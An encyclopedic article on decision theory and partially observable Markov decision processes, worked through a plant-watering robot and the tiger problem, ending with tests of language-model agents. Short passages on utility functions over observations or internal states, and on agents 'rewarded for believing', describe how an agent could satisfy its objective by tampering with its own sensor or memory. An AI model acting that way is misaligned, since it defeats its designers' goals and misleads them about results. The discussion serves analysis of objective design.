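# Partially observable decision problems and utility functions for AI agents

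## States, observations, outcomes and utility

In a partially observable decision problem, an agent must choose actions without seeing the state of the world. It receives observations that depend on the state but may leave much of it uncertain, and it acts on the beliefs it forms from them. Under the standard theory, it should take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

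This subject combines two older theories that AI researchers adopted from other fields. Decision theory, developed by economists, mathematicians and philosophers, deals with preferences and the utility functions that express them in numbers. The theory of partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which came out of operations research, deals with hidden states, noisy sensors and plans that run over many steps.

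In a partially observable decision problem, an agent that computes everything correctly and always picks the action with the highest expected utility under its own beliefs may or may not bring about what its designers wanted. Whether it does depends in good part on what the designers chose as the utility function's input.

In this field, words like "prefers" and "believes" are technical terms that don't imply an inner life. A robot prefers one option to another if its program ranks the first higher, and its beliefs are the probabilities it computes with.

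### A robot and a plant

Take a robot that looks after one potted plant. In the morning it can water the plant or wait. The soil is either dry or wet, the robot cannot see which, and its model of the world gives dry soil a probability of 0.3. The designers have put a number on each of the four things that can happen:

| | Soil dry (probability 0.3) | Soil wet (probability 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 10 | −2 |
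| Wait | −10 | 0 |

Watering dry soil rescues the plant, and leaving dry soil alone is the disaster. Watering wet soil does a little harm. The two expected utilities are

EU(water) = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1.6

EU(wait) = 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3

so the robot waters, even though the soil is probably wet. A robot that settled on the most probable state and acted as if that were the truth would wait, and would be making a mistake. The errors are lopsided: a needless watering costs 2 compared with waiting, and a missed one costs 20. If p is the probability of dry soil, watering comes out ahead whenever 10p − 2(1 − p) is greater than −10p, which means whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

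Decision theorists keep three things apart in an example like this. Acts are what the agent can do, states are the features of the world that it is uncertain about, and outcomes are what finally matters, such as a rescued plant or a soggy one. A random variable ties them together. Write W for the set of ways the world could be. A random variable is a function that assigns a value to each member of W, so its value is uncertain just as far as the world is. Every act a has one, X_a, which gives the outcome of that act in each way the world could be. X_water has the value "rescued plant" where the soil is dry and "soggy plant" where it is wet. Apply the utility function u to those outcomes and the result is a numerical random variable, with the values 10 and −2, whose mean is the expected utility:

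EU(a) = Σ_w P(w) · u(X_a(w))

The statistician Leonard Savage based his 1954 decision theory on acts, which he treated as functions from states to outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the advantage of this approach is that it separates beliefs, which concern states, from desires, which concern outcomes. A designer can therefore get one right and the other wrong.

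### Why the average, and why these numbers

Nothing so far justifies averaging utilities. One old defence appeals to the long run. If the robot faces the same choice on thousands of independent mornings, then by the laws of large numbers its average utility is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected utility, so the policy with the higher expected utility will almost surely do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists the gaps in this argument. Many decisions are made only once or a few times, and trials are often not independent. For example, a patient who stays ill after one course of antibiotics is more likely to stay ill after the next.

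Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, illustrates the difficulty with a choice between saving one person for certain and taking a 1 percent chance of saving a thousand. If every life counts equally, the gamble saves ten people in expectation, so expected utility favours it even though it will probably save nobody. The gamble's better average over many repetitions doesn't reassure someone who will face the choice only once. Carlsmith thinks better support comes from theorems that derive expected utility from conditions on preferences.

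The best known is due to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Its objects are lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome in some set, with the probabilities summing to one, and one can mix two lotteries by playing the first with probability α and the second with probability 1 − α. The agent ranks all lotteries, and the theorem places four conditions, the axioms, on the ranking:

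1. Completeness: for any two lotteries A and B, the agent prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.
3. Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of A and C is worse than B.
4. Independence: if it prefers A to B, then it also prefers a mixture of A with any third lottery C to the mixture of B with C in the same proportions.

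Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher expected utility. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) rewrote the conditions and the proof for a finite set of outcomes in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Carlsmith's informal version of the proof also works for the plant example. The best outcome (dry soil, watered) gets utility 1, and the worst (dry soil, left alone) gets utility 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees that there is some chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, that the robot would rank equal to it. That chance is the outcome's utility. With the numbers in the table, wet soil left alone has utility 0.5 and wet soil watered has utility 0.4. Independence then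 lets us replace each outcome inside a lottery with its equivalent gamble on the best and worst outcomes. Watering becomes a 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 chance of the best outcome, and waiting becomes a 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 chance. Since every option is now a gamble between the same two outcomes, the agent should choose the one with the larger chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the option's expected utility.

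The figures 0.58 and 0.35 describe the same preferences as 1.6 and −3, because adding 10 to each number in the table and dividing by 20 converts the second scale to the first. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, then so does c·u + d for any positive c and any d, and no other function does. Utility is unique up to scale and origin, much like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. So a utility of zero has no special meaning, and one agent's 10 cannot be compared with another's without some further assumption.

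Ranking the outcomes does not give an agent enough information to act under uncertainty. If the utility of watering wet soil were −9 instead of −2, the four outcomes would keep their ranking. But watering would have an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−9) = −3.3, slightly worse than the −3 for waiting, so the robot would leave the plant unwatered.

### How much the axioms settle

Each axiom has its critics. The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the option it started with and less money. Completeness is harder to defend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, many philosophers hold that rationality doesn't require anyone to rank, say, two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Continuity implies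 that a small enough chance of death is worth accepting for ten dollars. Many people find this wrong, yet the same people would accept the small risk of being killed while crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar note.

The proof relies most heavily on the independence axiom, which is also the most criticized. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais proposed a pair of choices that many people answer in a way the axiom forbids. The encyclopedia's version uses a hundred numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Most people choose the certain $2,400. In the second choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and the other payoffs stay the same. Many people now choose the option that could pay $2,500. No utility function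 fits both answers, because the first requires 0.34·u(2400) to be greater than 0.33·u(2500) + 0.01·u(0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

This counts heavily against expected utility as a description of people, but less against it as a standard for machines. If people are moved by the misery of having thrown away a certain $2,400, a designer who cares about that misery can include it in the outcome, and the conflict disappears. Carlsmith makes this argument, but the more freely outcomes can be redescribed, the less the axioms exclude. An agent that pays to swap an apple for an orange, the orange for a pear and the pear for an apple looks like a money pump, until someone proposes that it values apples more in the afternoon than in the morning. Carlsmith answers that such an explanation may be available and still be false. The theorem concerns the preferences an agent actually has,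 and working out what those are is a separate and harder task.

Expected utility imposes consistency, as Carlsmith puts it, but the axioms don't restrict what an agent values. If every sign in the plant table is reversed, the robot wants the plant dead, so it waits, with an expected utility of 3 against −1.6. Its preferences still satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

Expected utility theory also gives little guidance about beliefs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Savage's theorem derives both a probability function and a utility function from a sufficiently rich set of preferences, but these are the probabilities the agent acts on, and they may be inaccurate. An AI agent gets its probabilities from its world model, which is its representation of how states change and produce observations, and the axioms don't require that model to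 be accurate.

### Hidden states over time

The robot in the example makes a single choice, but real agents act repeatedly, changing the world and gathering evidence as they go. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström described the general framework for such problems in 1965, and operations researchers developed it for decades before it became common in AI.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, gave the form that AI researchers generally use. A POMDP is a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

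- S is a set of states. For the plant, these are dry and wet.
- A is a set of actions, here water and wait.
- T gives the transition probabilities: T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Watered soil becomes wet, and wet soil left alone dries out with some probability.
- R is the reward function: R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. For the plant it is the table of four numbers.
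- Ω is a set of observations, for instance the two readings of a cheap moisture sensor.
- O gives the observation probabilities: O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

If the last two items are removed and the agent can see the state, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

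The agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards, usually with a discount, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite. Kaelbling and colleagues note that γ can also be read as the probability, at every step, that the run continues, with the agent valuing all rewards equally. Reward and utility are different things, although writers often use the words interchangeably. A reward belongs to a single step, while the discounted sum of rewards over a whole run is a utility function whose outcomes are complete runs. It is a special kind of utility function because it adds up step by step.

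A history is the sequence of the agent's actions and observations so far. A belief state is the agent's probability distribution over states, given its history. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history, or to every belief state.

Either kind of policy will do because the belief state, if the agent computes it properly, contains everything in the history that bears on the present state. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four cells, the third of which is its goal. The other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that runs into a wall stays put. At the start the robot gives each of the three non-goal cells a probability of one third. It moves east, does not see the goal, and its beliefs shift to 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east with the same result they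 are 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so the robot is now fairly sure that it is in the last cell. To choose its next move it can forget both steps and keep the four numbers. (The rule for computing them is Bayes' rule, and planning with them is a subject of its own.)

A policy that lists an action for each history grows exponentially with the length of the history, as the section *Partially Observable Decision Processes* in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes. A policy over belief states avoids this growth, but belief states over n states form a continuous space of n − 1 dimensions, which no table can list. Exact solutions are therefore impractical for most large problems, but approximate ones can be good enough for real machines. *Generalized Object Search* (Zheng, 2023) modelled the search for lost objects as a POMDP, and a Boston Dynamics Spot robot running the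 system found a toy cat under a couch in less than a minute.

In their 1998 paper, Kaelbling and colleagues define the problem as finding the best way to behave "given a complete and correct model of the world dynamics and a reward structure". This definition assumes that the agent's beliefs are as good as its evidence permits and that the reward function expresses what its designers want. Much of the trouble with real agents starts when these assumptions fail.

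### What a utility function can be a function of

In a POMDP the reward depends on the state and the action. The agent never sees the state, but that does not matter to the definition. A designer could have chosen something else. Draw a line between the agent and its environment, and four kinds of thing are available: states of the environment, the observations that cross the line inward, the actions that cross it outward, and the internal states of the agent itself, its memory and beliefs. A utility function can take any of these as its argument, or several together, or a whole history. Here is what each choice might look like for the plant robot:

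| Argument | Example of a utility function |
|---|---|
| States of the environment | 10 if the plant is alive at the end of the month, otherwise 0 |
| Observations | 1 for every morning the sensor reads "wet" |
| Actions | 1 for every time the robot waters |
| Internal states | 1 for every morning the robot's probability for wet soil is above 0.9 |
| Whole histories | 1 if the robot never waters twice without a reading of "dry" in between |

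For a robot of the second kind, anything that makes the sensor read "wet" is as good as wet soil. A robot of the third kind needs no sensor and will overwater and kill the plant. For one of the fourth kind, a change to its own memory would be enough. The last example rewards a pattern over time and depends only on what the robot can check in its own records. Combinations are common. The original table of four numbers is one, since it depends on both the soil and what the robot does. Utility can also depend on the agent's decision rule, for instance on how closely it matches the rule an experienced gardener would follow. Preferences can also be defined over events, such as a button being pressed some day, without complete descriptions of the world.

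These agents can be hard to tell apart from their behaviour. As long as the sensor is accurate and the robot cannot interfere with it, a robot whose utility depends on wet readings waters the plant at sensible times, much like one whose utility depends on the plant staying alive. A thermostat is harder to classify, because one could describe it as valuing a certain room temperature, sensor reading or internal setting, or the action of heating whenever the reading is low, and each description fits everything it does. In general, one can construct many types of utility function that lead to the same behaviour. The simplest is a reasonable but uncertain guess at what the agent is maximising.

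An agent's behaviour sometimes rules out a type of utility function. For example, in a world that consists of one switch, an agent might flip the switch at every step even though it could do nothing. Unless it values both positions equally, its utility must depend on something other than the switch's position, perhaps the flipping, because otherwise it would stop at the position it prefers. Worlds this small are rare, and to know what a realistic agent's utility depends on, a designer has to inspect the agent's internals or have built in the utility function from the start.

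### From utility over states to utility over histories

An agent with a utility function over states faces an obvious difficulty: it can never evaluate that function, because it never sees the state. What it can do is average over the states its history leaves possible. Let h be a history and s whatever the utility function depends on, which may be the final state or the full sequence of states. Define

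u(h) = Σ_s P(s | h) · u(s)

Nothing is lost in the exchange, as far as choosing a policy goes. The expected utility of a policy π is the sum over states of their probability under π times their utility. Split the probability of each state among the histories that could accompany it, then change the order of the sums:

EU(π) = Σ_s P(s | π) · u(s)

= Σ_s Σ_h P(h | π) · P(s | h) · u(s)

= Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_s P(s | h) · u(s)

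= Σ_h P(h | π) · u(h)

The second line uses the fact that, given the history, the policy provides no further information about the state. This is because a policy affects the world only through its actions, which the history records. A policy's expected utility is therefore the same whether we calculate it over states or over histories.

Suppose the plant-watering robot has a moisture sensor, and its model predicts the following over thirty mornings. The soil is dry and the sensor reads "dry" on eight mornings, the soil is wet and it reads "dry" on two, the soil is dry and it reads "wet" on one, and the soil is wet and it reads "wet" on nineteen. The probability of dry soil before a reading is still 9/30, or 0.3. After a reading of "dry" it is 8/10, and the history "read dry, watered" has utility 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6. After a reading of "wet" it is 1/20, and the history "read wet,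 waited" has utility 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5. Watering after a "wet" reading would give −1.4, so the robot waits. Its policy is therefore to water only when the sensor reads "dry". Averaging over histories gives this policy an expected utility of (10 × 7.6 + 20 × (−0.5)) / 30 = 2.2 per morning. Averaging over states gives the same result, (8 × 10 + 2 × (−2) + 1 × (−10) + 19 × 0) / 30 = 2.2.

Any utility function over states therefore yields one over histories, but only given a model that fixes P(s | h), and the agent uses its own model. Suppose the sensor corrodes and reads "wet" every morning, but the robot's model doesn't change. The robot waits every morning and assigns each history a utility of −0.5. The soil is dry on three mornings in ten, so the true average is −3, even though the designers chose the right utility function over states and the robot maximised its expectation without error.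 A robot with no sensor would have watered every morning and averaged 1.6. For the agent's maximising to serve its designers, u(s) must express what they want, and P(s | h) must be accurate enough for the choices the agent faces.

The conversion also cannot be reversed. Suppose wet soil is divided into two conditions, one with healthy roots and one with rotting roots. The moisture sensor does not distinguish them, and the model assigns them equal probability after every history. One designer does not care about roots and keeps the original utility table. Another cares a good deal, and adds 6 to the utility of every outcome with healthy roots in wet soil and subtracts 6 from every outcome with rotting ones. Leaving wet soil alone now has a utility of 6 or −6 instead of 0, but the average over the two conditions is still 0. The average for watering wet soil is still −2. Every history therefore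 has the same utility for both designers, so their robots will behave identically.

Each u(h) is a weighted sum of the values u(s), so the conversion multiplies the list of state utilities by a matrix with one row for each history, one column for each state, and entries P(s | h). Two utility functions over states give the same utility function over histories whenever the matrix sends their difference to zero. Here the difference is +6 for one state and −6 for another, and the matrix columns for those two states are equal. If there are more states than histories, some nonzero difference must be sent to zero, whatever the probabilities are. Some utility functions over histories don't come from any utility function over states. If two histories leave the agent with the same beliefs about s, the formula gives them the same utility, so it can't represent a robot that values a reading of "wet"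 for its own sake unless the designer counts the reading as part of the state.

The merger can matter when the robots gain a new action. Suppose someone gives both robots a fungicide that cures rotting roots and harms nothing, but applying it reduces utility by 1. When the soil is wet and the roots are equally likely to be healthy or rotting, the second designer's robot treats the plant because treatment has an expected utility of 6 − 1 = 5, compared with 0 for leaving it alone. The first designer's robot never treats the plant because it assigns −1 to treatment and 0 to leaving it alone. Before the robots had the fungicide, nobody could have distinguished them using records of their actions or the utilities they assigned to their histories.

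## The tiger problem: when to gather information and when to act

The plant robot gave up nothing to get its sensor reading. Gathering evidence usually takes time, money or the patience of the person who has to answer, so an agent must decide when it knows enough to act. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrated that decision with a small problem that researchers still use as a test.

An agent faces two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a reward, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. At each step the agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives -100, and listening gives -1. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger growl from the correct side 85 percent of the time. Whenever the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a door chosen at random and the problem starts again.

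### Updating on a growl

Suppose the agent has belief state b, takes action a and observes o. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state s′:

b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a) · Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b)

The agent's model supplies both factors in the numerator. The chance of the observation is O(s′, a, o). The chance that the world is now in s′ is a sum over the states it might have been in before:

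b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ_s T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The denominator is the same for every s′ and makes the new probabilities sum to one.

Listening doesn't move the tiger, so here the sum over earlier states is just the old belief. An agent that starts at 0.5 and hears a growl from the left moves to

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

and a second growl from the left takes it to

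0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97

If the second growl comes from the right, the belief returns to 0.5. Each growl multiplies the odds that the tiger is on that side by 17/3, so two growls from opposite sides cancel, and the belief depends only on how many more growls have come from one side than the other.

### How many steps are left

Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right door then has an expected value of 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. This is −45 when p is 0.5, −6.5 when p is 0.85 and about 6.7 when p is 0.97. If the agent has one step left, it can instead listen, which is worth −1. Opening the door is better only when 110p − 100 is greater than −1, so p must be above 0.9. One growl is therefore not enough, even though an agent that acted on it would be right 85 percent of the time.

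With two steps left, the best policy is always to listen first, according to Kaelbling and colleagues. If the agent opened a door first, the tiger would be reshuffled, and the agent could only spend its last step listening, with no chance to use what it heard. Listening first lets it make a better-informed choice at the end. Calculation confirms that listening first is always optimal, though it sometimes ties with opening first. Once the agent's belief that the tiger is behind a particular door passes 51/52, or about 0.98, one more growl cannot change its decision, so listening and then opening earns exactly as much as opening and then listening.

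Starting from 0.5 with three steps left, the agent's best plan is to listen twice, then open the opposite door if both growls came from the same side and listen again if they didn't. The growls agree with probability 0.745, so the plan is worth −2 + 0.745 × 6.68 + 0.255 × (−1) = 2.72. With two steps left, starting from 0.5 is worth −2.

That difference changes the policy at four steps. Opening a door now leads to a fresh start worth 2.72, so an agent that is sure enough will open at once. The threshold is about 0.933, which matches the interval in the paper. It is slightly higher than the 0.9 at the last step because an agent with steps remaining can wait until it is more certain.

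For a version of the problem that never ends, Kaelbling and colleagues added a discount factor and computed the best policy for longer and longer horizons. The policy's structure stopped changing at 56 steps, and at 105 their program could no longer detect any difference between successive solutions. The controller they extracted from this policy keeps listening until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, then opens the opposite door. It doesn't need to calculate probabilities as it runs, only to remember which side leads and by how much.

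It may seem odd to stop at two, since a lead of three would make the agent nearly certain. The following table compares three versions of the controller (ignoring the discount):

| Lead required | Chance of opening the safe door | Average listens per door | Net reward per door | Net reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 1.0 | −7.5 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | 5.2 | 0.98 |

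Waiting for a lead of three earns more per door opened, and an agent that will open only one door should do it. But when the problem repeats after each door, every extra listen delays the next reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, waiting for a lead of two is worth about 19.4 from the start, and waiting for a lead of three is worth about 16.3.

The controller gathers more evidence before opening a door when listening is less accurate. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy from 85 to 65 percent, it opened a door only after hearing the tiger five more times on one side than on the other. They also point out that no known formula bounds the size of the best controller in terms of the size of the problem, and that for some endless problems no finite controller is optimal.

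### Treating beliefs as states

The controller can forget the order of the growls for the same reason that the robot in the row of four cells could forget its earlier moves. The belief state is a sufficient statistic, a summary that leaves out nothing relevant. Each new belief depends only on the old belief, the action and the observation. The chance of each future observation and the expected reward of each action also depend on the past only through the belief, so two agents with the same belief face the same prospects, whatever each has heard. Twenty growls can come in 1,048,576 different sequences, but they can leave the agent with only 21 different beliefs.

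This lets us replace the original problem with another one in which nothing is hidden. The agent cannot see where the tiger is, but it can see its own belief. So we take belief states as the states of a new Markov decision process, the belief MDP, and keep the same actions. From a belief of 0.85, for example, listening leads to 0.97 with probability 0.745 and to 0.5 with probability 0.255. The reward for taking an action in a belief state is the average over the states it might be in:

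ρ(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) · R(s, a)

The value of a belief state under the best policy then satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(b) = max_a [ ρ(b, a) + γ · Σ_o Pr(o | b, a) · V(b_o) ]

where b_o is the updated belief after observing o. The best action maximises the reward expected now plus the discounted value of the belief state it leads to. Nothing in the equation labels an action as information-gathering or as practical. Kaelbling and colleagues regard this as a strength of the framework, since most actions do some of both. A robot that drives into a dead end learns something from the crash.

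### What a growl is worth

The belief MDP has infinitely many states, but the shape of its value function makes it manageable. A policy tree is a complete plan for a fixed number of steps. It specifies a first action, then another action for each observation that might follow, and so on. Each tree has one expected total reward if the tiger is on the left and another if it is on the right. At belief p, the tree's value is the weighted average of those two numbers, so its value plotted against p is a straight line.

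With one step left there are three trees, each with its own line: 110p − 100 for opening the right door, 10 − 110p for opening the left door, and −1 for listening. The agent picks the best tree for its belief, so the optimal value function is the upper edge of all the lines. This edge is made of straight pieces and can only bend upwards, so it is piecewise linear and convex. With two steps left there are 27 trees, but only five are best for some belief. One of the five listens, then opens the right door if the growl comes from the left and listens again otherwise. Its value is 7.35 if the tiger is on the left and −16.85 if it is on the right, so its line is 24.2p − 16.85. In problems with more states, the same argument applies with planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts instead of lines. For an endless discounted problem, the optimal value function is still convex but may have infinitely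 many pieces.

The value of information follows from this shape. Before the agent listens, its belief is the average of the beliefs it might have afterwards, weighted by how likely they are. From 0.5 it will go to 0.85 or 0.15 with equal probability, and the average of those is 0.5. If the agent committed to one policy tree in advance and ignored the growl, it would expect the same total as before, because the tree's value is a straight line. Choosing the best tree after each growl can only improve on that. So

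value of information = Σ_o Pr(o | b) · V(b_o) − V(b) ≥ 0

and the agent should pay for an observation when this is greater than the cost. The value is zero when one tree is best after every possible observation. An observation that can't change what the agent does is worth nothing to it, however surprising it may be.

Observations can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose the agent may walk away for a reward of 0, and the game ends once it opens a door or leaves. Without listening, its belief is 0.5 and it should walk away. After one growl its belief is 0.85, but opening a door is still worth −6.5, so it should still walk away, and listening has only reduced its reward by 1. After two growls it should open a door if they agree and leave otherwise. They agree with probability 0.745, and opening is then worth 6.68, so the expected reward is about 4.98, or 2.98 after subtracting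 2 for listening twice. An agent that valued observations one at a time would leave without listening and miss this gain. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the optimal policy as involving something like a value-of-information calculation, only more complex, and the joint value of observations is one of the complications.

### Rewarded for believing

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, under the formula for ρ(b, a), the agent seems to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". If so, the easiest way for it to earn a reward would be to become convinced that things are going well. They answer that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model of the world, so the beliefs match the true frequencies of the states, and ρ is the reward the agent will actually get on average.

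The answer is right, but it needs several assumptions:

1. The true state is one of those in the model, and the agent's initial belief gives every state its true frequency.
2. The transition and observation probabilities are correct for every action the agent might take, including any that affect its own sensors.
3. The agent calculates each update exactly, from an accurate record of what it did and observed.

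Under these conditions, when the agent has a belief of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, the tiger is there 97 percent of the time. The agent also cannot cheat by manipulating its own beliefs. Its expected belief after listening equals its present belief, so it cannot expect listening, however often, to make it more confident that a particular door is safe. To earn more reward, it has to make better choices or change the world. These assumptions don't guarantee that the reward function R expresses what the designers want.

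Suppose now that the agent's hearing is only 65 percent accurate, but its model still uses 85 percent. It waits for a lead of two, reaches a belief of 0.97 and expects to gain 6.7 by opening. The tiger is where the agent thinks it is only 78 percent of the time, so opening is actually worth −14.7. After subtracting the penalty for listening, the agent expects a net gain of 4.0 per door but loses 18.4 on average. It would lose less by listening forever. In the version where it may walk away, the agent expects a net gain of 2.98 from listening to two growls but loses about 10 on average. The value of information can therefore be negative when the model is wrong.

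An agent can also lose reward by misjudging how its observations are related. If the second growl is an echo that always repeats the first, each growl is still right 85 percent of the time, but the second adds no information. The agent treats the growls as independent, so its belief about the tiger's location always reaches 0.97 after two listens, and it opens a door with a true expected value of −6.5. In both examples, the agent has the right reward function and makes no arithmetic errors in maximising its expected reward.

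An agent might notice that its model is wrong. If its true accuracy is 65 percent, two successive growls agree 54.5 percent of the time, but the model predicts 74.5 percent. To use that evidence, the agent must be uncertain about the model itself. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes the standard remedy, the Bayes-adaptive POMDP, which treats the unknown probabilities as part of the hidden state. The agent then learns how accurate its hearing is while it looks for the tiger. This weakens the assumption that the model is correct but doesn't remove it, because the true probabilities must still be among those the agent considers possible. An agent that considered various accuracies but assumed independent growls would never discover the echo, and would mistake the perfect agreement for a sign of excellent hearing.

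### The cost of planning

Even with a correct model, finding the best policy can take too much computation. The tiger problem has more than 14 million policy trees with four steps. Planners avoid most of them by building longer trees only from shorter ones that are best for some belief. The witness algorithm, which Kaelbling and colleagues introduced, avoids even more. It keeps a set of trees and searches for a belief state (the "witness") at which some other tree would do better. It then adds the best tree for that belief and repeats the search until no witness exists. In their experiments, the algorithm became impractical at around 15 states and 15 observations.

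A method that is fast on every problem is unlikely to exist. According to *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), finding the best policy for a finite number of steps is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes, and a PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any of them. Accepting a policy that is close to the best doesn't help in general. *Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes* (2009) states that no fast algorithm can guarantee a good approximation unless P equals PSPACE, which few computer scientists believe.

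POMDPs that never end can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves them all, even with unlimited time. The proof turns any program into a POMDP whose value depends on whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can decide for every program (the halting problem). *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) applies this construction to agents that maximise their average reward per step, and shows that no algorithm can even approximate the best value to within a fixed error.

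*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) extends this to discounted rewards and says that finding near-optimal solutions is undecidable there too, which seems too strong. Discounting makes distant rewards negligible, and Kaelbling and colleagues note that a long enough finite horizon approximates the infinite-horizon problem as closely as one likes. In the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 238 steps changes the total by less than 0.01. An algorithm can therefore find a near-optimal solution by solving the finite problem, though this may take far too long.

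Practical planners give up guarantees for speed. Chattopadhayay and Halder's survey includes point-based methods, which compute values only for a sample of the beliefs the agent is likely to reach, and POMCP, which simulates many possible futures and searches the most promising ones. *Convex Is Back* (2025) trains neural networks to estimate the value of belief states, and uses the convexity of the value function to guide the training. The tiger problem is one of its test cases.

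The simplest approximation, QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. This happens to work in the tiger problem. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that could always see the tiger would earn 200, so QMDP values listening at −1 + 0.95 × 200 = 189 and opening a door at 110p + 90, where p is the probability that the tiger is behind the other door. It therefore opens a door when p is above 0.9, just as the best controller does. But it listens only because listening delays the decision for a small penalty. If we add an action that has zero reward and reveals nothing, QMDP values it at 190, and the agent waits forever instead of listening.

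### Paying for information directly

One response to planners like QMDP is to reward information for its own sake. Active inference, a framework that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, does this by having the agent minimise its expected free energy. In the POMDP version given in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025), this amounts to maximising the sum of two terms: the information the agent expects its observations to provide, and the expected log-probability of those observations under a distribution that represents its preferences. The second term raises the problem of agents that can manipulate their own observations, which is the subject of the next section.

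The amount of information in bits differs from the value of information. In the version of the tiger problem where the agent may walk away, the first growl provides 0.39 bits about the tiger's position, and the second is expected to provide 0.21. (A fair coin toss provides one bit.) The first growl alone is worth nothing for the decision, but once the agent has heard it, the second is worth 4.98 in expected reward. A bonus for information would help a short-sighted agent by encouraging it to listen the first time. However, it would also reward the agent for a full bit if it learned which of two equally likely names the tiger has, even though the name is irrelevant to the decision.

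An agent that solves the belief MDP doesn't need a bonus for gathering information, because the Bellman equation already counts the better choices that information makes possible. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) concludes that minimising expected free energy approximates this optimal policy, with the information term compensating for the failure to plan around what the agent will learn later. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) gives conditions under which minimising expected free energy matches the optimal policy exactly: the agent knows the transition probabilities, it reaches the minimum of free energy, and its preference for reward becomes so strong that it outweighs everything else.

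An exploration bonus can still help an approximate planner. Pinductor, a system from *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), uses a language model to help build a POMDP from observations, plans with that POMDP, and revises it as new experience comes in. In tuning, Pinductor worked best with an exploration bonus, while a competing system that had access to the hidden states during learning worked best without one.

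### Tests of language-model agents

A typical language-model agent reads a growing log of its actions and observations and picks the next action. The log contains everything needed to compute the belief state, but the agent doesn't compute one explicitly. Chattopadhayay and Halder tested how much this matters by giving the tiger problem to gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When the model was given only the latest observation, it opened a door on its first turn in all 40 episodes, after hearing one growl, and found the safe door in 32. Asking it to keep a written summary of its beliefs made no difference. When it was given the exact probabilities, computed by a separate program, it listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door and was right in 38 of 40 episodes. An agent that starts with one growl and waits for a lead of two would listen about 1.7 more times and be right 97 percent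 of the time, so the model's behavior with exact probabilities was close to the best policy.

The result is fragile, though. When Chattopadhayay and Halder repeated the set-up on 25 episodes, the model was right in only 21, or 84 percent. They had planned a much larger study with six methods for comparison but could afford to run only three. Newer models may well behave differently.

The test suggests that the model could choose sensibly once it had good probabilities. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) found something similar in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, using a different puzzle. One of several boxes contains a prize, and the agent knows the probability for each box. It can either check a box or commit to one. Each check multiplies the eventual prize by a factor γ below 1. The agent should commit once its probability for some box exceeds γ, and otherwise check the most likely box. Qwen3-8B, a small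 model that reasons before it answers, could follow this policy when the prompt stated the probabilities.

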